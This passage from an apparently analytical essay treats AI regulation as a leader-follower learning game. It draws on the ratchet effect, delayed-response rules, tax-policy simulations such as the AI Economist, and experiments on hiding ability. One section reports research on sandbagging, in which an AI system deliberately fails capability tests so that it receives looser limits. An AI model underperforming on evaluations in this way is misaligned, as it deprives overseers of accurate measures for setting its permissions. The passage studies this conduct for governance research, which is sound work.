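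The follower cannot push the leader below its maximin value, the best result the leader can guarantee itself however the follower behaves. This protection is weak in the audit example. A developer that behaves as if its cost were cx² faces an audit rate of 1.5/c, so the more it exaggerates, the fewer audits it gets. At c = 50, the audit rate is 0.03, the developer's total cost is about 0.6 and the regulator's loss is 29.9. The regulator can guarantee itself a loss of no more than 30 by never auditing, so at this level of exaggeration its audits gain it almost nothing. In practice, a developer could claim only costs that the regulator found believable.

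To deceive well, a developer has to know what the regulator wants. Yu and Chen (2024), in *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, found that a follower that observes only its own rewards cannot do better than best-responding, but one that also knows the leader's rewards can manipulate the leader. In the following example, the first number in each pair is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's.

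| | Follower plays b₁ | Follower plays b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a₁ | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.05 |
| Leader plays a₂ | 0.2, 1 | 0.3, 0.1 |

An honest follower always plays b₁, so the leader learns to play a₁ and the follower earns 0.1. A manipulative follower answers a₁ with b₂. This lowers its payoff by 0.05 each time, but the leader now earns only 0.1 from a₁, compared with 0.2 from a₂, so it learns to play a₂ and the follower earns 1. Frontier developers are probably in the better-informed position, because governments usually publish the aims of their rules and often the reasoning behind them.

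The harm also depends on how much manipulation a developer can afford. Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, study a leader that estimates a follower's private characteristics from noisy observations. They give the follower a budget C for departing from its best response over T rounds. They measure the leader's regret, meaning its total shortfall compared with a leader that knew the follower's characteristics from the start. For the best learning method, worst-case regret grows in proportion to

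max{log T, min{C, T}}.

With little manipulation, regret grows only with the logarithm of T, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero. If the manipulation budget grows in proportion to the number of rounds, the average shortfall never disappears. The proof also shows that better statistics are not enough, because a leader that can distinguish accurately between two similar followers will treat them differently, and one of them may then gain by imitating the other. The result holds even if the follower is not perfectly rational.

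A little manipulation by the follower can help a leader whose learning method is biased. In one of Güçlü and colleagues' examples, the follower's distortion partly cancels an error in the leader's estimates, so the leader does better until the manipulation budget gets too large. A regulator could not rely on this unless it already knew the direction of its own error.

### The ratchet effect

Economists noticed the same problem in centrally planned economies long before anyone described it as deceiving a learning algorithm. A factory that exceeded its target could expect a higher target the following year, so managers held output down. Economists call this the ratchet effect and have since tested it in the laboratory.

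*Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) models the effect over two periods. A planner offers a firm a bonus for each unit of output without knowing whether the firm is highly productive. After seeing the first period's output, the planner writes a new scheme. If the firm has revealed high productivity, the new scheme leaves it only the minimum profit it needs to operate. If a productive firm has produced as little as an unproductive one would, it keeps some additional profit in the second period. A productive firm therefore weighs the profit it loses by producing less in the first period against the profit it protects in the second.

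Three outcomes are possible. If hiding is cheap, productive firms always hide and the planner learns nothing. If it is expensive enough, they produce what suits them and the planner learns everything. In between, productive firms hide some of the time. With squared costs, the planner gets full honesty only if the first-period bonus is at least

√(δ/g) times the value of a unit of output,

where δ is the weight the firm puts on the second period and g is the fraction by which the less productive type falls short of the more productive one. (The value of output here allows for the cost of raising the money to pay the firm.) With δ = 0.9 and one type half as productive as the other, the bonus has to be 1.34 times the value of the output. If the gap is only 10%, it has to be 3 times that value. Small differences are thus the most expensive to detect, although the planner also gains less from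 detecting them.

A planner may respond by setting terms that only the productive firm will accept. The productive firm then has more reason to reveal itself, because hiding would mean producing nothing. Freixas and colleagues show that this can be the best policy over two periods even when a planner concerned with one period would keep both types in business. The equivalent in AI regulation would be an entry requirement so strict that some acceptable developers stayed out of the market.

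A regulator may have no way to get full honesty from every developer. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1985) shows that, in a related two-period model, no first-period scheme leads every type of firm to reveal itself, and many types behave alike instead.

The regulator could avoid much of the problem by promising not to use what it learns against the firm. Freixas and colleagues suggest several reasons why planners rarely make such promises. A planner can break its promises, and its successors may not feel bound by them. A plan that covers every contingency is also hard to write, especially when new information will arrive from other sources. All these reasons apply to AI, where a government would have to say today how it will treat a company that turns out to be good at a kind of testing nobody has invented yet.

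Freixas and colleagues expected the ratchet effect to appear well beyond central planning, including in price regulation and car-emission standards. For a frontier developer, the equivalent of exceeding a target would be showing that it can meet a demanding safety standard cheaply. If the regulator responds by making that standard compulsory and then looking for the next one, the developer has a reason not to show what it can do. This can happen even if the developer has no private knowledge of its costs. Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* models a job whose difficulty neither the worker nor the employer knows. If the worker shirks, the employer concludes that the job is hard, and the worker gets better terms later. This model may fit AI better than the older ones do, because developers themselves are often unsure how much work it takes to make a new system safe.

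These models have one firm, while a frontier regulator deals with several. *Turning the Ratchet* (2024) finds that a principal with several long-lived agents can regain its power to commit because its relationships with them depend on one another. The single-firm models may therefore overstate how much developers would hide.

### Waiting before acting on the evidence

A regulator can reduce the reward for pretence by responding slowly. Haghtalab and colleagues analyse a leader that uses each response only after D rounds have passed. Suppose the follower's payoff lies between 0 and 1 in every round and it discounts the future by a factor γ per round. Whatever it does today can change its payoffs only from D rounds onwards, and all of those payoffs together are worth at most

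γ^D/(1−γ)

today. It will therefore never give up more than this amount in the present round, and its behaviour stays within that distance of its best response.

With γ = 0.9 and a tolerated error of 0.1, the condition is 0.9^D/0.1 ≤ 0.1, which first holds at D = 44. (Haghtalab and colleagues' slightly more cautious formula gives 47.) If a round is a quarter of a year, the regulator has to wait 11 years. At the end of 2026, it would be setting rules on evidence from the end of 2015, before researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

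Even that figure assumes an impatient developer, since a discount factor of 0.9 per quarter means valuing money a year away at about a third less than money today. If the developer discounts by 10% a year instead, the same calculation with quarterly rounds gives a delay of 226 quarters, or more than 56 years.

The bound covers the worst case, and a shorter delay can stop some kinds of pretence. In the audit example, a delay of 15 periods makes it unprofitable to pass off a cost of 5x² as 10x². Smaller exaggerations stay profitable at longer delays, up to 21 periods for 6x² and 26 for 5.5x², because the sacrifice shrinks with the square of the exaggeration while the later gain shrinks only in proportion to it. At 44 periods, the developer can still profitably exaggerate by about 1%, which would hardly affect the regulator. A delay of around 20 periods might be a reasonable compromise in this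 example, since a developer passing off its cost as 6x² raises the regulator's loss only from 21 to 23.75.

A legislature could impose some of this delay by fixing the dates on which an agency may revise its rules. But a developer's behaviour just before a review would then affect the rules almost at once. Haghtalab and colleagues avoid this by alternating between two learning processes, so that the evidence from one batch of rounds goes unused during the next. This at most doubles the leader's total regret. They also suggest that a third party could withhold the information.

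All these arrangements rely on commitment. The regulator must leave its rules unchanged for years, even if it learns of a cheap way to make systems safer, and the developer must believe that it will. An exception for accidents would probably do little damage, because developers gain nothing by faking an accident, but an exception for news that safety costs less than expected would bring the ratchet effect back.

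### How speed decides who leads

Slowness also affects which side leads. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies a decision-maker and a population that repeatedly adapt to each other. If one side moves much faster, it can settle on its best response before the slower side moves again. The slower side can then anticipate that response when it chooses its action, which makes it the leader. A regulator that announces a rule first is still not the leader if it changes the rule as soon as developers respond.

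Spam filtering shows how the roles can change. If an email provider keeps the same filter for months, spammers write messages to get past it. If the provider retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, a sensible spammer has to consider how the filter will react to them. Some ride-share drivers have taken advantage of a fast pricing algorithm in this way. They logged off together, waited for the algorithm to raise fares in response to the shortage, and then logged back on.

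Both a decision-maker and the people it scores may prefer that the people lead. In one of Zrnic and colleagues' examples, the decision-maker predicts an outcome with linear regression, and people can alter their data by up to 2 units to raise their scores. If the decision-maker leads, people use the full 2 units. If people lead, they stop at 1 unit because they know that heavy manipulation will make the decision-maker give the data less weight. With a true effect of size 1, having people lead reduces the decision-maker's loss from manipulation from 0.4 to 0.25 and raises people's average gain in score from 0.4 to 0.5.

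The audit example gives a less favourable result for the regulator. A regulator that reacts only to the developer's latest effort has no reason to audit unless it counts fines as income, in which case it would set q = 0.1(1−x). The developer knows that more effort will bring fewer audits, so it works somewhat harder than it would in simultaneous play.

| Who leads, if the regulator keeps the fines | Audit rate | Effort | Regulator's loss | Developer's cost |
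|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 0.29 | 0.57 | 18.6 | 4.1 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.17 | 24.3 | 1.5 |
| Developer | 0.07 | 0.29 | 20.9 | 1.4 |

The regulator still does best by leading, but if nobody believes its announcements, both sides do better when the developer leads than when neither does. A regulator that cannot commit might therefore benefit from reacting quickly and predictably.

Zrnic and colleagues assume that the decision-maker can measure how fast the other side adapts and choose its own speed to match. Online platforms can often do this, but governments usually cannot, because legislative calendars, consultation periods and court challenges set their pace. This slowness should make a government the leader on decisions that developers can change in weeks, such as which requests a model refuses. Developers may lead on slower decisions, such as building data centres, if an agency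 can amend its guidance before construction is finished.

Leading also does little for a regulator that does not know which rule to choose. In Zrnic and colleagues' method, the decision-maker repeatedly makes small random changes to its rule and observes the results. Their upper bound on the average shortfall shrinks with the fourth root of the number of revisions, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many revisions. Their simulations ran for 50,000 revisions by the slower side, whereas a regulator that revised its rules once a year would make ten revisions in a decade.

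### Steering developers that are also learning

Developers may need time to find their own best responses. A common assumption is that a player uses a no-regret algorithm, which means its average payoff eventually gets close to what the best single action would have earned in hindsight. As *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains, a leader that already knows its Stackelberg strategy only has to hold it fixed against such a player. The follower then faces an unchanging environment and learns the best response to it.

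A leader that does not know the follower's payoffs cannot, in general, steer a learning follower to the Stackelberg result. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) construct two games that differ only in the follower's payoffs. The leader knows it is playing one of the two, but not which. For any method the leader uses, there is a no-regret follower that makes the leader's total shortfall from the Stackelberg result grow in proportion to the number of rounds in one of the games, so further experience never closes the gap.

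The result depends on "no regret" being a weak requirement, which a follower can satisfy while making deliberately misleading choices, as long as the average loss from them becomes negligible. A regulator therefore cannot conclude that a developer is revealing its costs because it does well under the rules over time. But the theorem establishes only that some troublesome follower exists for each method. It does not establish whether any company behaves like that follower.

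Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar also show that a good estimate of which actions lead to which responses is enough, even if the leader does not know the follower's exact payoffs. The leader can then choose an action slightly inside the region that produces the response it wants, so that a small error in the estimate does not change the response. This is the same precaution as auditing slightly more than the formula requires. The leader can obtain such an estimate if it knows enough about how the follower learns. In one case, the follower has only two actions and always adjusts in the direction that raises its payoff. In another, it uses a standard learning algorithm whose settings the leader knows.

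For a regulator, the equivalent would be knowing who approves a company's releases, what evidence they see, and how quickly a new cost changes their plans. Internal records might reveal some of this. But a company is less predictable than an algorithm with known settings because it can replace its managers or change its procedures, including in response to being watched.

### Capability that developers can hide but not fake

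In the results on false payoffs, a follower can imitate any other follower. Real companies and AI systems can't always do this, because some claims require proof. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, build a theory around one such limit. An AI system can deliberately fail a difficult test problem that it is able to solve, which researchers call sandbagging, but it cannot pass by pretending to have an ability it lacks.

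In their model, a designer tests an AI system and then decides how large an action to permit, which could stand for a spending limit or a level of access to tools. A system with capability c can take actions up to c. Its bias b is how far its preferred action exceeds the one the designer would choose. If the designer knew both numbers, it would set the limit at the lower of c and 1 − b.

Suppose one system has a capability of 0.7 and a bias of 0.1, while a stronger one has a capability of 0.9 and a bias of 0.4. The designer wants to limit the weaker system to 0.7 and the stronger one to 0.6. The stronger system can score 0.7 on the test and receive the looser limit, so the plan fails. If the biases are swapped, the ideal limits are 0.6 for the weaker system and 0.9 for the stronger one. The stronger system then has no reason to underperform, and the weaker one cannot score high enough to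 earn the higher limit.

Bergemann and colleagues prove more generally that testing gives the designer everything it could achieve with full knowledge if more capable systems are less biased. If more capable systems are more biased, testing does no better than a single limit for all systems.

The sandbagging result carries over to companies fairly well, because the only tool it requires is permissions, which governments can grant and withhold. A developer can submit a weakened version of its model for testing or stop a test before the model reaches its best score, and it has a reason to do so if the rules get stricter as measured capability rises. A regulator that considers the strongest developers the most dangerous is therefore in the unfavourable case, unless it can measure capability in a way the developer does not control.

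The theory treats claims of safety and claims of capability differently. A developer cannot fake the ability to build a powerful model, but it can make a model appear unable to help with a cyberattack by concealing that capability. Likewise, a company can deny having a cheap and effective safety method, as in the audit example, but it cannot demonstrate a method it lacks, provided that the demonstration tests the method itself and the company cannot simply train its model to pass.

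Other parts of the theory suit AI systems much better than companies. Bergemann and colleagues assume for some of their mechanisms that rewards are free and unlimited, since a designer can simply raise a number in a training process. But a government has to pay for subsidies, and it cannot usefully fine a company more than the company is worth. The theory also assumes that the designer commits to its scheme in advance, which is easier for someone writing a training program than for a legislature that voters can replace.

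In one mechanism that relies on such rewards, each AI agent reports on the others, and its reports are scored against what the others say about themselves. Frontier developers know a lot about one another, partly because they hire from the same small group of researchers. But they also have reasons to damage a rival with a bad report or to agree with it on a common story, and a government could not offer rewards large enough to outweigh every such reason.

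Concealment is harder for a company than for an AI system, which can underperform on its own. A company that hides a cheap safety method or a model's full ability may have to rely on the silence of everyone who worked on it. In Güçlü and colleagues' terms, protecting whistleblowers would reduce the developer's manipulation budget. Unlike an 11-year delay, it would not require the regulator to ignore what it learns.

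## Simulations in which both levels learn

A government may revise a rule only a few times in a decade, but a computer can revise one millions of times if it also simulates the people or companies living under the rule. Researchers have mostly used such simulations to design taxes. In the most developed simulations, the taxpayers also learn, so the computer tests each tax on taxpayers that have had some chance to adapt.

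Researchers let the taxpayers learn because of the Lucas critique. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that data on behaviour under one policy are a poor guide to behaviour under another, because people change what they do when the policy changes. In the audit example, a regulator that had never audited anyone would have seen only developers that made no effort. It might conclude that developers never make any, although an audit rate of 0.3 would produce an effort of 0.6.

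### How the AI Economist works

The best-known simulation of this kind is *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), from the research arm of the software company Salesforce. Four simulated workers on a grid collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. The least skilled worker earns 11.3 coins per house and the most skilled earns 22.2. A worker's payoff rises with its coins and falls with its labour. In training, the less skilled workers learn to gather and sell materials, and the most skilled one learns to buy them and build, without being assigned these jobs.

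A planner acts as the regulator. At the start of each of ten tax years, it sets an income tax rate for each of seven brackets, and the simulation later shares the revenue equally among the workers. The planner can see what the workers own and trade but not their skills or payoffs. It tries to maximise equality multiplied by productivity. Equality runs from 0, when one worker has everything, to 1, when all have the same, and productivity is the total number of coins. Higher taxes usually raise equality and lower productivity.

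The workers and the planner all use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually favours the actions that earned more. The workers' learning is the inner loop and the planner's is the outer loop. Zheng and colleagues compare the arrangement to a Stackelberg game, but both sides update throughout the same training run. If the loops were nested, the workers would be trained to completion under each candidate schedule before the planner tried the next.

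### Keeping the training stable

Joint training is unstable because each side keeps changing what the other should do. A worker that has learned to build many houses under low taxes may find building unprofitable after the planner raises taxes. The planner also judges each new tax schedule by the behavior of workers who are still adapted to the old one.

The problem is worst at the beginning, when everyone acts more or less at random. A worker may try building houses just when a random tax takes nearly all of its income, learn that work earns almost nothing, and stop working. The planner then cannot learn what a sensible tax would achieve.

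In *The AI Economist*, a revised version of the work, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) used three curricula, or schedules that make the task harder in stages. Workers first learn in an economy without taxes, where labour reduces their utility only a little at the start and more as training goes on. Taxes come next, with a cap on rates that rises gradually from 10% to 100%.

The third curriculum controls how randomly the planner sets taxes. It uses entropy regularisation, which gives the planner a bonus for spreading its choices evenly over the possible tax rates. The bonus is large when taxes first appear, so the workers experience many different schedules and learn how to respond to each. As the bonus shrinks, the planner begins to favour the schedules that work best. In the notation of the two-level model, the workers learn much of the response ω*(θ) before the planner starts relying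 on it to choose θ.

The training settings also make the planner learn more slowly than the workers. In the four-worker version, the workers' network updates 40 times on each batch of experience and the planner's only 4 times, and the workers' learning rate is three times the planner's. This is a loose form of timescale separation, although the workers never finish adapting before the planner moves.

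### Matching and beating a known formula

Zheng and colleagues first tested the method on a problem with a known answer. In this simple economy, 100 workers each make one decision, how many hours to work, and no worker's choice affects another's. The economist Emmanuel Saez had derived the best tax rate for such a case in 2001. At income z it is

τ = (1 − G) / (1 − G + αe),

where G is the average weight that society places on an extra coin for people earning more than z, and α compares the number of people earning about z with the number earning more. The last term, e, is the elasticity of income, the percentage by which income falls when the share of each extra coin that people keep falls by 1%. The planner had no knowledge of the formula, but it arrived at nearly the same tax schedule and the same level of welfare.

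In the economy with trade and building, the planner's taxes scored 16% higher than Saez's formula on equality times productivity in the 2020 version. Compared with no taxes, they raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%. In the 2021 version, the gain over Saez's formula was 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten. On a second measure, which gives more weight to the welfare of poorer workers, the gains were 8% and 2%. The formula was a stronger baseline in 2021 because Zheng and colleagues gave it whichever elasticity made it perform best, whereas in 2020 they had estimated the elasticity from the workers' incomes.

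The tax rate depends heavily on the choice of elasticity. In the four-worker economy, a standard regression on incomes and taxes gives an elasticity of about 0.87, but the formula works best with about 3. If G is 0.4 and α is 1.5, the formula gives a tax rate of 31% with the first elasticity and 12% with the second.

Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the discrepancy to trade between the workers. When the planner raises the rate in the second-highest bracket, only the most skilled worker pays it directly. That worker then buys less wood and stone, which lowers their price and so also reduces the income of the two least skilled workers. The regression misses this effect because it treats each worker's response as independent of the others'. A regulator could make the same mistake by estimating each AI developer's response separately, even though developers buy from and compete with one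 another.

### Tax avoidance nobody programmed

The workers also learned to pay less tax by alternating between years of high and low income. This worked because both the planner and Saez's formula often set lower rates on high incomes than on middle incomes. Suppose the rate is 40% on the first 100 coins and 10% on anything above that. A worker that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80 in tax, while one that earns 200 in one year and nothing in the next pays only 50. The 2021 version reports no such behaviour under the US federal schedule, where rates rise with income and alternating would raise the workers' tax.

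The planner's gains over Saez already account for this avoidance, because the workers could practise it throughout training. A simulation like this could help a regulator find loopholes before a rule takes effect, but only those that use actions the programmers made available, such as working more in one year than in another. The workers in the AI Economist could not hide income or move abroad.

### The test with human participants

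Zheng and colleagues also tested a tax schedule on people. They recruited US-based workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to play the building game in groups of four. Participants earned $5 plus a performance bonus of up to $10. Each group played under four tax systems in random order: no taxes, US federal rates, Saez's rates, and an AI-planner schedule that the paper calls "Camelback" because of its shape.

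The researchers had to simplify the game. They switched off trading because none of the interfaces they tried was usable enough, and they counted only building as labour. People also produced less than the simulated workers, so the researchers divided the tax brackets' income limits by three. They did not retrain the planner.

The first batch excluded 6 of 57 episodes for very low output. In the rest, the Camelback schedule did about as well on equality times productivity as Saez's and the US federal rates, and was significantly better only than having no taxes. In the second batch, which kept 60 of 68 episodes, Camelback significantly outperformed all three alternatives on the measure that favours poorer participants.

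These results are encouraging because people behaved quite differently from the simulated workers. For example, they often blocked one another's access to wood and stone, which the simulated workers had not learned to do. But the experiment tested only rates that stayed fixed throughout an episode, whereas the planner behind the 16% gain could change its rates every year. Nobody would revise the rates in response to the participants' behavior, so they had no reason to mislead the planner. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about followers who try to influence future rules.

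### Giving followers time to adapt

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the specially trained workers with 100 copies of a language model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each worker received a written biography, such as that of a 32-year-old entrepreneur who dislikes high taxes, and a skill level drawn from US census data. At each step, it chose its weekly hours of work. Another copy of the model acted as planner and could shift each tax rate by up to 20 percentage points at the start of a tax year. The workers and planner learned from a written record of what they had tried and how well it had worked, and their weights did not change during the simulation.

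The researchers varied the number of steps in a tax year and measured how close the planner came to the best achievable welfare. The table adds the approximate number of tax years in each run, which is total steps divided by steps per year.

| Steps per tax year | Total steps | Tax years | Share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 310 | 39 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 600 | 38 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 2,000 | 31 | 84.9% |
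| 128 | 6,000 | 47 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 6,000 | 23 | 90.0% |

Karten and colleagues attribute the pattern to timescale separation. After a tax change, workers' payoffs kept shifting for up to 120 steps. With 8 steps a year, the planner evaluated each tax schedule when workers had barely begun to respond to it. With 128, their response had nearly settled, and waiting longer brought no further benefit.

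The number of revisions does not explain the difference, because the planner with 8-step years made more of them than the planner with 256-step years. Total experience might explain it, because the workers in the shortest run had only 310 steps in which to learn, and some of them may have been working the wrong hours whatever the tax was. A run of 6,000 steps with 8-step years would help to separate the two explanations.

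Even the better runs left room for improvement. In a version with the seven US tax brackets, the planner's schedule raised welfare by 93% over the federal rates, but a simple search that started from that schedule and adjusted the rates found a nearby one that raised it by 114%.

The audit example shows how a regulator can misjudge a developer's costs by drawing conclusions too soon. Suppose effort x costs the developer 5x², and the developer starts at zero effort and closes a fifth of the gap to its best response at each step. At an audit rate of 0.3, its best response is 0.6, but after three steps it has reached only 0.29. A regulator that assumes the developer has finished adapting will infer a cost of about 10x², twice the true figure. It would reach the same conclusion if a deceptive developer deliberately stopped at 0.3.

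The regulator therefore halves the audit rate. At the new rate the developer's best response happens to be 0.29, where it already is, so it stays there. The regulator now infers the correct cost and goes back to an audit rate of 0.3, which starts the developer moving again. If the regulator revises the rule every three steps, the first five periods look like this:

| Period | Audit rate | Effort at the end | Cost the regulator infers |
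|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 10.2x² |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 5.0x² |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 6.8x² |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 5.0x² |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 5.8x² |

The swings get smaller, so if the developer is honest, the error from acting too soon eventually corrects itself. The regulator could avoid most of this error by waiting. After ten steps at a rate of 0.3, the slow developer reaches an effort of 0.54, and the regulator infers a cost of 5.6x². Waiting also helps the regulator tell a slow developer from a deceptive one, whose effort would still be 0.3. A deceptive developer could pretend to be slow, but only by continuing to raise its effort for as long as the rule stayed in place.

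In practice, a regulator would have to know when the developer had finished adapting. Karten and colleagues could check this directly because they recorded every worker's payoff. A regulator could instead wait until the developer's behaviour stopped changing, but frontier developers release new models several times a year, so their behaviour may never settle.

### Simulated regulators and AI companies

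Researchers have also simulated AI regulation itself, usually with language models in the main roles. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had three copies of the same model play a regulator, a developer and a user. The user decides whether to adopt the AI system, the developer decides whether to make it safe, and the regulator decides whether to enforce the rules. They make these decisions without communicating.

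The commitment problem is present in the payoffs. If the user adopts the system, the developer gets 3.5 for complying, 2.5 for not complying when the regulator enforces the rules, and 4 for not complying when it doesn't. The developer should therefore comply only if it expects enforcement. But once the developer has complied, enforcing the rules lowers the regulator's payoff by at least 0.5.

In a second version, users adopt AI only if the regulator has a reputation for enforcing the rules. At the lower enforcement cost, the regulator now earns 3.5 by enforcing against a compliant developer and nothing by being lenient, so its reputation substitutes for commitment. Game theory predicts cooperation in this case. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o mostly behaved as predicted, but with the same payoffs, copies of Mistral Large refused to adopt AI as users, made unsafe systems as developers, and did not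 enforce the rules as regulators.

Buscemi and colleagues keep the payoffs fixed even when the agents play ten rounds, so their regulator never revises a rule. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds a group of commentators to a similar game as a fourth player, and they investigate either developers or regulators. In *Regulator-Manufacturer AI Agents Modeling* (2024), a regulator issues new rules at every step, and ten simulated manufacturers decide whether to comply. But the manufacturers respond only once to each set of rules, so they have no time to adapt before the next set arrives.

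*Both eyes open* (2023) uses simple fixed strategies instead of language models. Its AI companies see how much effort a regulator puts into vetting before they choose how safe to be. Some are always safe, some are never safe, and others are safe only if the vetting is good. Only this last group behaves like the follower in a Stackelberg game. If a regulator faced a mixture of the three and assumed that every company responded to vetting, it would overestimate the value of vetting.

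The simulation closest to the two-level model concerns regulated companies in general. He (2026), in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, simulated markets of 80 firms over 240 periods. A rule limits how much risk a firm may take, and the firms learn which of seven strategies pays best, from exceeding the standard to openly breaking it. They also copy profitable competitors. He compared five kinds of regulation:

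| Regulation | Harm to consumers | Share of firms just inside the limit | Amount of rule change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague rule, never revised | 0.175 | 0.367 | 0 |
| Precise rule, never revised | 0.202 | 0.411 | 0 |
| Precise rule, revised when harm or crowding at the limit rises | 0.194 | 0.409 | 0.244 |
| Precise rule, revised by a learning regulator | 0.183 | 0.382 | 3.111 |
| Precise rule, revised, with partly random audits and checks on actual harm | 0.177 | 0.380 | 0.200 |

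The learning regulator reduced harm but changed the rules about 13 times as much as the regulator that followed a simple formula. Firms in the model move only part of the way towards a new strategy in each period, so a regulator that keeps changing the rules seldom sees a settled response. He suggests that the learning regulator may have had too little training, and that its goal gave too little weight to stability.

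The last regulator in the table did better without carrying out more audits. Most of its advantage came from checking harm directly. Removing those checks raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the random element of the audits raised it only to 0.179. This suggests a regulator gains more from measuring the outcome it cares about than from revising a limit more cleverly. The low harm under the vague rule is weaker evidence, because He assumed that precise rules let firms adjust faster and copy one another more easily.

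### Whether language models respond as companies would

Two recent projects give reasons to be careful about using language models to stand in for companies. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play AI companies in a race with no regulator. Each round, a company develops either safely, advancing by 1, or unsafely, advancing by 1.5. The leader at the end wins a prize, but the more often it chose unsafe development, the more likely it is to lose everything.

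The researchers first checked whether the models understood the game. Some recalled the rules well but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated their expected payoffs. Giving them the correct arithmetic or relabelling the two choices could change how they played. Even models that chose unsafe development about equally often reacted differently to their rivals and to being ahead or behind. A simulation might therefore match the average behaviour of real companies but still fail to predict how they would react to a new rule, which is what the regulator needs to know.

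Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, compared simulations with records of real AI policies. They asked language models which groups a policy would affect and whether each would benefit or suffer. On 153 policies, one model considering all the groups together predicted better than separate models that each played one group. Letting the separate models read one another's answers and revise their own made almost no difference. The correct answers came from published expert analyses, so the test measures agreement with experts more than the actual effects on the groups.

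In another experiment, Le and colleagues took 121 proposals that one simulated organisation had persuaded another to accept, and replayed the decisions under different conditions. The second organisation took the proposed action 5.8% of the time without the proposal, 35.5% with the full argument for it, and 40.5% when the researchers merely listed the action as an option. The agents rarely thought of the action themselves. Real companies, by contrast, employ lawyers and engineers to find responses that a rule's drafters did not list.

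### From simulated taxpayers to AI developers

Simulated followers are easier to learn from than frontier developers. Each of the 100 workers in the LLM Economist supplies only about 1% of the evidence the planner uses, far less than each of a handful of developers would. The workers also have nothing to gain from misleading the planner about the taxes it will settle on. In the AI Economist, a worker's rewards end with the ten-year episode, while the planner keeps learning over many thousands of episodes, so the workers who learned to avoid taxes were gaming only the current rules. Neither project tested its planner against followers who hold back to get easier rules later, as the theory of the ratchet effect predicts they would.

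The planners also had far more attempts than a government gets. In the LLM Economist, 6,000 steps at 128 steps a year allow about 47 revisions, which would take a government 47 years at one revision a year. The run with 256-step years did equally well with about 23 revisions, still far more than any AI law has had. The AI Economist's planner trained for a billion steps, or millions of simulated tax years. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that the method depends on accurate simulators and can settle on a poor policy without any sign that something is wrong.

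A regulator that already knows more needs fewer revisions, so better information about developers' costs could replace many rounds of trial and error. The AI Economist's planner chose among about 1.8 billion tax schedules (21 possible rates in each of seven brackets) and started with no theory of how workers would respond. The regulator in the audit example lacks only one number, which it can work out from a single observation of an honest developer that has finished adapting.

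Another way to reduce the number of revisions to a real policy is to make most of them in a simulation and apply only the result, as Zheng and colleagues did with the Camelback schedule. Whether this works depends on how well the simulation withstands the Lucas critique. The 2021 version of the AI Economist claims to escape the critique because its simulated workers adapt to every policy. This is true within the simulated economy, where the planner never relies on habits formed under an old tax. But the programmers chose the workers' payoffs, skills and possible actions. If they chose wrongly, or if a new policy changes any of these in the real economy, the simulated workers will adapt to conditions that differ from the real ones.

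Tax researchers can check some of these choices against decades of data on incomes and working hours. Nobody has comparable data on what safety costs a frontier developer, and that cost may change with each new generation of models. A simulation built on the wrong cost would produce the wrong rule. In the audit example, underestimating the cost by half eliminated the benefit of auditing.

A regulator can still use such simulations to compare rules under many different assumptions. The model was rerun with 96 combinations of settings, such as how fast firms learn, how much they copy one another and how strongly consumers avoid risk. More precise rules still tended to push firms closer to the limit, and stronger checks on actual harm still tended to reduce it. A result that holds across such a range does not depend on guessing one company's costs correctly, although it still depends on the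 list of strategies the programmer gave the firms.

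## Experiments and records from outside AI

Real factories, carmakers and banks have worked under rules that depended on what a regulator could learn about them, and researchers have compared what these businesses reported with what they did.

### Learning to hide ability

The ratchet effect arises only if managers think ahead to next year's target. Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, tested in the laboratory whether people do. Chinese students and Chinese managers who had dealt with planners played a game between firms, which knew their own productivity, and planners, who did not know the firms' productivity.

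Game theory predicts that the productive firms in this game will end up always hiding. Participants moved towards this outcome only gradually as they repeated the game, and never fully reached it. The planners could therefore learn more than the theory predicts, especially in the early rounds.

When the researchers multiplied the payments by five, participants played significantly more strategically at the start. Describing the game as one between planners and managers, rather than abstractly, also made participants who were managers play more strategically, but it had little effect on the students. Play changed over time in much the same way in every version.

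If only some developers hide their costs, a regulator still gets some useful evidence. In the audit example, suppose that half of all developers have costs of 5x² and half have costs of 10x². Only honest low-cost developers choose an effort of 0.6, while high-cost developers and low-cost developers pretending to have high costs both choose 0.3. If one in five low-cost developers pretends, 83% of the developers choosing 0.3 really have high costs. If four in five pretend, the figure falls to 56%. A regulator that studies developers' costs early, before they have had much practice at hiding them, should get better evidence than one that waits.

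Frontier developers would probably start out more strategic than the students did, since they have far more money at stake and employ people who deal with governments for a living. The experiment cannot show how much more strategic they would be. Fréchette reviewed experiments with different kinds of participants and found that an effect usually has the same direction in different groups, and that the differences are almost all in its size.

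### Auditors paid by the factories they inspect

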